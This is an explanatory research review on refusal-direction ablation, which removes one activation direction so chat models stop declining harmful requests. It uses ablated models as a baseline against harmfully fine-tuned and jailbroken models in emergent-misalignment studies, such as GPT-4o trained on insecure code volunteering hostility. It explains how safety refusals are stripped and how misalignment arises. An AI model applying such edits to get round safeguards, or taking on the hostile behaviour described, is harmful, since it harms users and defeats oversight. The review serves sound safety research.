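# Refusal-direction ablation as a baseline for telling non-refusal from learned harmful intent in language models

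## Removing refusal from a language model and using the result as a baseline

Refusal-direction ablation is an edit that stops a chat model from declining harmful requests. A chat model is a language model (a program that predicts text piece by piece) further trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. While processing a request, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the edit removes one direction from them. The edit requires no examples of harmful answers. Researchers call the result an ablated model, or more loosely an "abliterated" one.

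Ablated models can help researchers separate two effects of fine-tuning on harmful data. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a chosen dataset. If the dataset is harmful, the model usually stops refusing, and it may also absorb something from the examples, such as their content, tone or apparent aims. Some models fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task went on to give harmful advice or voice hostility toward people when the user had asked for nothing harmful, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Someone who looks only at the fine-tuned model cannot tell which behaviors follow from the missing refusals and which came from the data. An ablated model also lacks the refusals but never trained on the data, so comparing the two should show what the data added, provided that the edit removed refusal and little else.

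### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers begin by training a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one. The resulting base model has only a weak tendency to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested the base version of the open model Llama-3.1-8B on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The model gave unsafe output for 65.5% of the prompts, some of which disguised the request. The paper then used three methods to train copies of the model to refuse. The unsafe rate fell to 34.3% with imitation of example answers, 6.7% with imitation of examples that reason about safety before answering, and 1.2% with preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

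Imitation of examples goes by the name supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token given everything before it. A lower loss means that the model finds the example answer more probable. To teach refusal, developers mix ordinary conversations with harmful prompts that they have paired with polite refusals. Few such pairs are necessary. According to earlier work that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) summarizes, a share of about 5% is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The same loss works just as well on harmful answers, and this is how harmful supervised fine-tuning operates.

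Reinforcement learning often follows. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed this stage for GPT-5. OpenAI had rewarded earlier models for correctly refusing or complying. The newer reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, but a partial answer that stays within policy can still score well. A model trained this way can answer fully, refuse, or give general guidance without the dangerous detail, so counting refusals would probably miss some of what it loses when someone removes its safety training.

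### Activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They stay the same until someone trains or edits the model again, while its activations differ for each input. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the activations for every later input, including inputs unrelated to the training examples. A narrow dataset can therefore have broad effects, though it does not have to.

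Most current chat models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token the model holds a vector, a list of numbers that starts as a representation of the token itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map to it, computes something, and "writes" by adding its result back. The stream does no computing of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the content of the stream after layer ℓ as a running sum:

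h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ (attention outputₖ + MLP outputₖ), for k = 1 to ℓ.

Here h₀ is the starting vector. Each layer's attention part moves information between tokens, and its MLP part (a small network) transforms the information at each token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing what the model does. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, each a combination of many coordinates, that correspond to something recognizable in the input or output.

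### Finding the refusal direction and deleting it

The refusal direction is the direction in a model's activations along which requests it refuses differ most consistently from requests it answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, isolated one in each of 13 open chat models by comparing averages. They ran a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations within each set, and subtracted one average from the other. With μ for the two averages, the normalized direction is

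r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

Dividing the difference by its length gives r a length of 1, so r represents only the direction of the difference. Suppose a model had two dimensions, and harmful requests averaged (4, 5) while harmless requests averaged (1, 1). The difference would be (3, 4), its length would be 5, and r would be (0.6, 0.8).

Ablation takes an activation h and removes whatever part of it lies along r:

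h′ = h − (r·h)r.

The dot product r·h measures how far h extends in the direction r. For r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product r·h′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so h′ has no component along r.

A second activation makes the consequence plainer. Take (5, 5), which is (2, 1) moved by exactly the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. Its dot product with r is 7, and removing 7 × (0.6, 0.8) again leaves (0.8, −0.6). Before the edit, later layers could tell these two activations apart. Afterwards they receive the same vector in both cases, and any decision to refuse that depended on the difference can no longer happen. Anything else that the model encoded along r disappears as well. (The toy model exaggerates this cost, since it loses one dimension out of two. A real model loses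 one out of thousands.)

Applied to activations, the formula has to operate at every layer and every token while the model runs. The same result follows from a permanent change to the weights:

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W,

where W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. In the example, I − rrᵀ is the matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6) once more. Because the stream is a sum of everything written to it, a stream whose every contribution lacks a component along r also lacks one. Arditi and colleagues show that the weight edit and the edit to activations are equivalent.

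Refusal-direction ablation uses harmful requests but no harmful answers, so the model cannot learn from the edit what harmful advice looks like or what sort of character gives it. The ablated model is therefore a candidate baseline for telling non-refusal from learned harmful intent.

The meaning of the deleted direction is less certain. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for what it does, and they allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. This matters because if r carries the model's recognition that a request is harmful, then the ablated model is less able to recognize the harm, which differs from recognizing it and complying anyway. Barez and colleagues add that a direction able to steer refusal need not be the only way a model represents refusal, and other structures could sustain residual refusal after the edit.

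### Four versions of one model

The full comparison uses four copies of the same chat model. Researchers leave the first unchanged, ablate the refusal direction in the second, and fine-tune the third on harmful examples. They fine-tune the fourth, a benign control, on harmless answers, ideally with the same prompts and training procedure as the third.

The control is needed because almost any further training can disturb a model. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of two chat models, although less than harmful training did. Without a control, some of this general weakening would be mistaken for an effect of harmful content. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark of emergent misalignment built around such controls. Twelve of its thirteen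 harmful datasets have a counterpart with the same prompts and good answers, and the control models' behaviour hardly changed on the paper's tests. This is good evidence that the test prompts themselves were not causing the harmful behaviour.

EMERGE scores eight behaviors, and for four of them, including dangerous content, it counts a refusal as good behavior. A model that had merely stopped refusing would therefore score as more misaligned on those four. Domingues and colleagues report refusal rates separately for this reason. An ablated copy also shows how high the misalignment score rises when researchers remove refusal.

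Suppose a researcher asks all four models a set of harmless questions and counts the answers that contain volunteered harm, meaning harmful advice, aims or attitudes that the user did not ask for. In this invented example, volunteered harm appears in 1% of answers from the original model, 3% from the ablated model, 2% from the benign control and 20% from the harmfully fine-tuned model.

| Difference between arms | Invented result | What it estimates |
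|---|---|---|
| Ablated − original | 2 points | Effect of losing refusal, plus any side effects of the edit |
| Benign control − original | 1 point | Effect of further training as such |
| Harmful − benign control | 18 points | Effect of the harmful answers, with lost refusal still mixed in |
| Harmful − ablated | 17 points | What remains once lost refusal is out, with the general effect of training still mixed in |

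One can try to remove both nuisances by subtracting benign training's 1 point from the 17, which leaves 16. That may subtract too much, because benign training also weakens refusal, and part of its 1 point could be lost refusal that the comparison with the ablated model already removes. On these numbers the learned part is between 16 and 17 points, so the choice hardly matters. It would matter a great deal if the ablated model had scored 17%, because missing refusals could then explain most of the harm, and the remaining 2 or 3 points could easily be noise.

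This arithmetic also works only if the effects of removing refusal and training on harmful examples are additive, and they may not be. Harmful examples might change a model's behavior more after its refusals are gone, in which case no single number would measure the effect of the data alone.

### What has to be true for the subtraction to work

All arms of the experiment must start from the same model, because two chat models with the same base can implement refusal differently. Nguyen and colleagues compared refusal directions across three training methods. In all three model families they tested, the directions from plain imitation and preference optimization resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning-based training. An ablated copy of one model is therefore a doubtful baseline for a fine-tuned copy of another.

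The ablated and the harmfully fine-tuned models should also comply with harmful requests at about the same rate, a condition called matched compliance. This condition often fails. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, ablated six models and separately fine-tuned the same six on text that was 98% benign and 2% harmful. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 98.4% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 24.9% after fine-tuning and 9.9% after ablation. The order reversed for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which refused 81.2% initially, 34.8% after fine-tuning and 70.6% after ablation. The ablated Qwen3-4B therefore poorly represents a model without refusal. If it produced less harm than the fine-tuned version, leftover refusals might be the whole reason.

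Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, came much closer to a match, with ablated and harmfully trained copies of two models all scoring near the top of a harmfulness scale. Stopping supervised fine-tuning early left the model less compliant than their other harmfully trained model, but training it longer degraded it further. They therefore warn that some of the damage they measured may reflect how the training ran rather than what it taught.

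A match also depends on how researchers count refusals. Many studies search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses a language model to identify refusals instead, because phrase matching undercounts them in fine-tuned models by an amount that varies with each model's style. Undercounting one model's refusals could make two models look matched when they are not.

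The hardest condition to meet is that the edit changes only refusal. Arditi and colleagues saw ablated models lose a little accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions whose popular answer is false, so the condition holds at best approximately. Subtracting the baseline understates the effect of the training data if ablation itself makes a model volunteer harmful content, and overstates it if ablation makes the model more guarded or less fluent.

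### What "intent" means in this comparison

The word "intent" suggests an inner wish, which the four-arm design cannot detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that attributing goals to language models is harder than attributing them to animals. An observer can safely assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can work out its beliefs from there. No comparable list of drives exists for language models, and whether they have any drives is disputed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recommends caution with mental vocabulary for a related reason. Calling an agent deceptive, for instance, implies that it gives out false information while privately representing the truth, but experiments often establish only that the information is false.

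In this comparison, learned harmful intent means a raised tendency, acquired from training data, to produce harmful advice, aims or attitudes across many prompts that do not call for them. Researchers can measure this disposition, which, like the solubility of sugar, consists in what would happen under a range of conditions. Some philosophers think that beliefs and desires are also just patterns of disposition. Even on that view, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it, showing that a system has beliefs and desires would require checking whether its dispositions as a whole are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. A rate of bad answers on a few dozen questions is far too little evidence to establish this.

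The measurement also depends on its rubric. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as misaligned if it shows malice toward people or a wish to control them, or if it promotes illegal or unethical acts, but not if it merely expresses a desire for more power. The grader is a language model that receives only text. A broader definition would give a higher rate for the same answers, which is harmless as long as the same rubric is used for every arm.

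### Three behaviors and what each would look like

Researchers have compared ablated or otherwise compliant models with harmfully trained ones on answer quality, volunteered harm and persona (the character a model presents through its self-descriptions, stated values and tone). A model that only lacks refusals should differ on each measure from one that has learned harmful intent.

| Behavior | If only refusal is missing | If the model has learned harmful intent |
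|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | Ordinary answers stay as accurate as before, and answers to harmful requests are about as competent | Ordinary answers go wrong in ways that would hurt whoever followed them |
| Volunteered harm | Close to the original model's rate on harmless questions | Frequent, including on subjects far from the training data |
| Persona | The same helpful assistant with the same stated values | The self-descriptions, values or tone of a hostile character |

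Answer quality is the weakest evidence of the three. Fine-tuning can damage a model, and a damaged model gives bad answers without any tendency toward harm. Errors that consistently lean toward harm, such as confident medical advice that is wrong in the dangerous direction, would suggest intent if the model still reasons well elsewhere. EMERGE tracks capability and coherence alongside each harmful behavior to help separate damage from intent. The quality of answers to harmful requests is weak evidence of intent, since a merely compliant model and a malicious one might both answer them well.

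How to interpret volunteered harm depends heavily on the questions. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts, ranging from users who are bored or need money quickly to users who are in distress or asking about dangerous activities. A good answer to someone in distress or asking about a dangerous activity sometimes requires withholding something, and a model without refusal may fail there for that reason alone. Any lapses by an ablated model should therefore cluster around those prompts, whereas learned intent should also show up when a user only says they are bored.

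An ablated model that says it will answer anything is describing itself accurately, which does not imply malice. A fine-tuned model's character can also change without becoming malicious. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has models answer questionnaires in various roles before fine-tuning, after harmful fine-tuning and after benign fine-tuning. It distinguishes a shift of the default assistant toward a darker character from a breakdown in the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Only the shift fits the prediction for learned intent. Kabir and Tiganj also gave their models personality questionnaires, but they treat the scores as descriptions of how a model responds to standard prompts and do not claim that it has a personality in the human sense.

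## The 2024 experiments that isolated the refusal direction

The ablation baseline comes from a study of how chat models represent refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model yielded many candidate directions because the researchers could average activations at any layer and at several token positions. They kept the candidate whose removal most reduced refusals, subject to two main conditions. Adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged.

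The second condition means that ablated models behave normally on harmless requests partly because of how the direction was selected. The check used only 32 harmless requests and covered only the probabilities for the first token of the reply, so it could have missed changes later in the reply.

### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues then gave each model 100 new harmful requests. The unedited models refused nearly all of them, while the ablated models refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. In the reverse test, the researchers added the direction to the activations and gave the models 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the tests show that refusal depends on the direction and that adding the direction is enough to cause it. An ablated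 Llama-3 8B could still write out a refusal sentence when the user asked for one, so the edit does not simply block stock phrases.

The amount of refusal that remained depended on the model and on its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, the ablated Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% under its default system prompt and 79.9% without one. The corresponding figures for Qwen 7B were 79.2% and 74.8%. Llama-2's default prompt contains an instruction to answer safely, but its wording does not explain the gap, because the ablated Qwen 7B still complied with 75.5% of the requests under the same prompt. Across twelve system prompts, the ablated Llama-2 7B's compliance averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points. Researchers therefore need to check an ablated model's compliance under the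 same system prompt they use in the rest of the comparison.

General ability mostly survived. On five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, ablated models lost less than 1% on average, and most of the differences were within the noise. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. Qwen 7B, however, fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K, so a small average loss does not guarantee a clean edit in every model. (TruthfulQA, where every ablated model lost accuracy, is not among the five.)

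### Ablation compared with fine-tuning on harmful answers

An appendix to the same paper contains an early version of the comparison between ablation and harmful fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on 243 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Another chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct, wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only those that automatic checks classed as unsafe and free of refusal phrases. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original, an ablated copy, and a copy with a fixed amount of the refusal direction subtracted from its activations.

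The refusal score below is the share of answers to harmful requests that contain a stock refusal phrase. The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classified as safe. The other columns give the loss defined earlier, averaged per token, on three sets of text: The Pile, which the researchers describe as scraped web text; Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers; and the original model's answers to 100 Alpaca instructions.

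| Version of Llama-3 8B Instruct | Refusal score | Safety score | Loss, The Pile | Loss, Alpaca | Loss, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Ablated | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
| Direction subtracted | 0.01 | 0.16 | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful answers | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

The ablated and fine-tuned models have almost the same refusal scores. Their safety scores differ more, but if those scores come from the 100 requests of the main experiment, the difference is between 15 and 8 safe answers, which could be due to chance. An answer can also be safe without being a refusal. For example, when a user asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B explained that it is round.

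The last column most directly measures how far each edit moved the model from its former behavior. Ablation raised the loss on the original model's own answers by 0.018, and fine-tuning raised it by 0.078. This means the ablated model assigned the tokens in those answers about 2% less probability on average than the original did, and the fine-tuned model about 7.5% less. Subtraction did the most damage because harmless requests contain little of the refusal direction, so subtracting a fixed amount pushes their activations to unusual values, whereas ablation removes only what is there.

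Fine-tuning lowered the loss on Alpaca from 1.912 to 1.626, while ablation raised it slightly. Arditi and colleagues suspect that Mistral's answers resemble Alpaca's in style, so training on Mistral's answers made the model better at predicting Alpaca's. If they are right, 243 examples taught the model a writing style as well as compliance. Researchers would want to separate this kind of additional learning from the loss of refusal, and here it seems to have been only stylistic.

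Ablation cannot teach a model a style of answering, since it gives the model no answers to imitate. An ablated model answers harmful requests with knowledge and habits it had before the edit, whereas a fine-tuned model may be drawing on its fine-tuning examples. Arditi and colleagues mention this difference because a good set of harmful answers takes effort to assemble.

The researchers made their comparison on one model and one dataset, and they did not test for volunteered harm. They offer only preliminary observations on persona. The ablated Llama-3 8B gave nearly the same answers as the original to a sample of harmless requests. When the researchers asked it which of five requests it would accept, it rejected the same three as the original model, so it still described its behavior as it was before the edit, although its reasons no longer made sense.

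### One refusal direction or several

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) complicated the claim that a single direction carries refusal. Instead of comparing average activations, the researchers optimized a direction until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it barely changed answers to harmless requests. They found whole regions of such directions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Each region is a cone, which consists of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative weights. The cones had up to five dimensions, but directions sampled from the larger cones worked less reliably, especially in small models.

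A model with a cone of refusal directions may still have only one refusal mechanism, because perpendicular directions can influence each other when later layers transform the activations in nonlinear ways. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened another, perpendicular one in later layers. They then applied a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly passed and still affected refusal, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together stopped refusal more often than removing the single direction computed from averages. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but the researchers optimized all the directions toward the same target answers and may have missed mechanisms that other targets would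 reveal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusals made for different reasons. They computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of request, including requests for help with crime, questions with missing information, tasks the model cannot perform, and questions that treat the model as a person. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and crime had a similarity of 0.92, but a general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Sampling error does not explain such differences, since directions computed from different samples of the same kind of request typically had a similarity of 0.95 or more.

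Adding almost any of the eleven directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the models refused nearly everything. The style of refusal varied, from moral objections to statements that an AI has no body. Joad and colleagues attribute the shared effect to a common core of internal features. They ranked the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each category and found that nearly 900 appeared in all eleven lists. The cut-off is generous, since ten features were enough to steer the model. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) also favors a common mechanism. It found that a refusal direction computed in one safety-trained language works in others.

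On this evidence, "single direction" describes the effect of one edit better than it describes how models represent refusal. Removing one well-chosen direction can disable most safety refusals because they share much of the same mechanism. But when Joad and colleagues removed directions computed from a single category in Gemma 2 9B, the model stopped refusing at most 14.1% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. The best direction from a more careful selection of requests raised that to 81.1%. Two research groups could therefore both report ablating "the refusal direction" while using very different baselines.

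After removal of a safety direction, Joad and colleagues' three models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in most of the non-safety categories. These refusals are mostly welcome in a control, since a model that says it cannot see a picture is being accurate. But harmful fine-tuning may teach a model to answer everything, including questions it cannot answer. The ablated model would then look more honest than the fine-tuned one for a reason unrelated to harmful intent. Leftover safety refusals, like those of the ablated Qwen3-4B, are a more serious problem because they can hide harm.

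Removing more directions would bring the baseline closer to complete non-refusal, but each removal deletes something else that the model may use. The optimized directions also make ablation less distinct from fine-tuning. Wollschläger and colleagues scored them partly by how likely they made the model to give harmful answers that an ablated copy of it had written. Harmful text therefore influenced the choice of direction, though it changed nothing else in the model. Ablating the optimized directions did about 40% less damage to TruthfulQA accuracy, on average, than standard ablation. Some of the side effects of standard ablation therefore come from the particular direction removed, not from the loss of refusal.

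### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The requests a model refuses are usually ones it also represents as harmful, so comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones cannot show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*) collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They then checked whether the activations for each group were closer to those for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

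Zhao and colleagues found that at the last token of the user's instruction, the model's activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction, the activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, and in Llama 2 its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

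Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They asked the model whether a given request could cause harm and allowed only the answers "Certainly" and "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, reversing the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

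This test gives good evidence for the harmfulness direction but weaker evidence about the refusal direction. "No" is the correct verdict on a cake, but it is also a refusal-like word. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" in the harmful example, where it is the wrong verdict if taken literally. Zhao and colleagues interpret the direction as pushing the model toward refusal words, whatever the question. When a reader of their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, they agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way.

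If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a model whose refusal direction has been ablated should still recognize harm. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, deleting the refusal direction r from a unit-length harmfulness direction leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.995, so nearly all of the harmfulness signal would survive. The model would comply with a request that it still represented as harmful. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and proposes training that ties them together so that an attack cannot easily suppress refusal alone.

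There are two reasons for caution. First, the calculation covers a single step, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that nearly perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers. Second, Arditi and colleagues found that in four base models, which had no chat training, activations on harmful requests already aligned with the refusal direction later found in the chat models, while activations on harmless requests did not. The direction may originally have represented something closer to harm, in which case ablation might remove part of that too. It may also have represented refusal from the start. Earlier work summarized by Joad and colleagues found substantial refusal in base models, although the mechanism is much weaker there than in chat models. Zhao and colleagues' question-and-answer test cannot settle the matter because it added the refusal direction but did not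 remove it.

They also examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests and found that the internal harmfulness signal had hardly changed. On harmful requests with persuasive framing, a detector based on this signal reached 75% accuracy in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. Since the signal survived fine-tuning, recognizing harm and complying anyway is not in itself a sign of learned intent. A model that has merely lost its refusals, as in ablation, would probably do the same.

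## Models trained on insecure code compared with models trained to comply

A model may answer harmful requests simply because it lacks refusals, but that explanation fits less well when nobody requested the harm. Betley, Tan and colleagues found such harm by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned behavior. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and when they asked whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". They posted the resulting study, *Emergent Misalignment*, in February 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. The study gave the phenomenon its name and included a model trained to comply with harmful requests, which allowed the first direct comparison between unrequested harm and harmful compliance.

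### Four fine-tuned models and eight questions

The insecure-code model was trained on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary help with Python and receives code with a security flaw that the answer never mentions. According to the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* version, the researchers removed all comments from the code and searched it for words related to security. Quanta Magazine (2025) noted that nothing in the data suggested enslaving humans or admiring Hitler, both of which appeared in the model's later answers.

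One of the study's three controls was a "jailbroken" model, trained by repeating a fine-tuning attack that other researchers had published. The name comes from jailbreaking, the practice of getting around a model's safety training.

| Model | Requests in training | Answers in training | Volunteered harm in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding tasks | Code with unmentioned flaws | About 20% of answers |
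| Secure | The same tasks | Secure code | None |
| Educational-insecure | The same tasks, with a request for flawed code and a legitimate reason | The same flawed code | Almost none |
| Jailbroken | Harmful requests | Compliance | Little |

The rates come from answers to eight free-form questions. For example, the user is bored, wants to make money quickly, offers to grant the model a wish, or asks what it thinks about gender roles. GPT-4o graded each answer separately for alignment and coherence.

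The eight questions probably exaggerate the effect. On 48 other questions that the researchers had preregistered, the insecure-code model's rate was 6%, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) interprets the gap as a sign of selection effects. A referee for *Nature* said that the rate on those questions was around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The researchers replied with higher rates from GPT-4.1 and argued that the existence of the effect mattered more than its exact size. That is a fair defense of the discovery, but size matters when comparing the model with a baseline, because a rate of 6% leaves much less room than 20% for a difference between models.

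### Why missing refusals do not explain the harm

Betley and colleagues also gave the models harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the insecure-code model mostly refused them. Futurism quoted him as writing that this model refuses far more often than a jailbroken one, yet acts more misaligned on several evaluations. The jailbroken model complied readily but volunteered little harm.

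Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If one patient understands speech but cannot produce it, and another speaks fluently but understands little, the two abilities must depend at least partly on different things. Here, the jailbroken model had lost more of its refusals than the insecure-code model, so it should have volunteered more harm if missing refusals were the cause, but it did not. If volunteered harm always came with harmful compliance, the insecure-code model should have complied with most of StrongREJECT, and it did not do that either.

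The model trained on insecure code volunteered more harm than the model trained to comply, even though it still refused more harmful requests. Lost refusals therefore cannot explain the extra harm, and this conclusion does not require the two models to comply at the same rate.

One of the *Nature* referees thought the refusal direction made the finding unsurprising. If refusals on every topic share one direction, training on a narrow dataset could plausibly disable them all. The researchers answered that this would explain misuse, where the model helps a person with harmful aims, but not harmful replies to innocent questions. I think the researchers are right on this point, because the insecure-code model still refuses some harmful requests.

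A broader version of the objection is harder to dismiss. The post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the model has lost its inhibitions and is reverting toward what it was before OpenAI added controls. Inhibitions could include refusals as well as restraint about opinions, tone and reckless suggestions, and a model might lose some and keep others.

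Experiments on base models count against this explanation, because these models have had no chat training to undo. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned base models on the code datasets and varied the labels on the two speakers. With the labels "User" and "Assistant", 58.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 2.6% after secure code. With the neutral labels "User_1" and "User_2", the rates were 5.6% and 1.6%. Training on insecure code therefore added harmful behavior, mostly when the model answered as the assistant.

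### What the educational control says about intent

The educational-insecure model learned to produce exactly the same code as the insecure-code model, and only the users' messages differed. Flawed code alone therefore cannot be enough to cause broad misalignment. Inserting a security flaw without telling the user suggests malice in a way that writing flawed code for a teacher who asked for it does not, and Betley and colleagues concluded that the dataset has to encode malicious intent for broad misalignment to occur.

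A little probability shows how this could work. Suppose that a model can produce text in the manner of a malicious character M or a helpful character H. After a request x and an answer y, the odds between the two characters are

P(M | x, y) / P(H | x, y) = [P(y | M, x) / P(y | H, x)] × [P(M) / P(H)],

assuming that the request alone favors neither. If M would put a flaw into ordinary code half the time and H would do so 1% of the time, one flawed answer multiplies the odds in favor of M by 50. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both characters might supply it 90% of the time, and the odds stay where they were. Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation. But it does favor changes that make the training answers more probable, and a shift toward M has that effect only when the user did not ask for the flaw.

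A referee objected that talk of the model perceiving deception was unjustified, because the educational requests might contain strong harmless cues that keep the effects of the training from spreading. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) provide evidence against that explanation. They added an instruction to be malicious to every insecure-code training example, then tested the model without it, and emergent misalignment almost disappeared. The instruction was not a harmless cue, yet it limited the misalignment much as the educational requests did. The meaning of the instruction also mattered, since one that described the hidden errors worked and a similarly worded one that left them out did not.

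Tan and colleagues suggest that such an instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. This explains the educational control without any inference about motives. It may also better explain another of their results, in which models trained on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became emergently misaligned. Models trained on popular tastes did not. A model can therefore acquire a tendency to produce harmful content unprompted from data that contains none. The researchers propose that the model somehow perceives malign intent even in the odd tastes, but this is difficult to test.

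Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found some misalignment in the educational control. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the same questions were surrounded by wording like that of the training requests, including a statement that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The secure-code model stayed near zero in both conditions. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% to 0.4% in comparable tests. At least in GPT-4.1, then, a legitimate reason did not fully prevent the harmful tendency, part of which remained tied to cues from the training data.

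Dubiński and colleagues found a larger hidden effect when they trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the plain questions. When the model was told to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0%. A low rate of harmful answers to everyday questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing harmful. Researchers also need to ask questions that resemble the training data, and to ask the baseline models the same questions in case the unusual format itself changes the answers.

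### What an ablated model would add

The jailbroken model is an imperfect example of non-refusal because it, too, learned from harmful answers. In their reply to the referee, Betley and colleagues describe it as the type of model that Arditi and colleagues' work is about. But unlike an ablated model, it may have learned content or a way of answering along with compliance.

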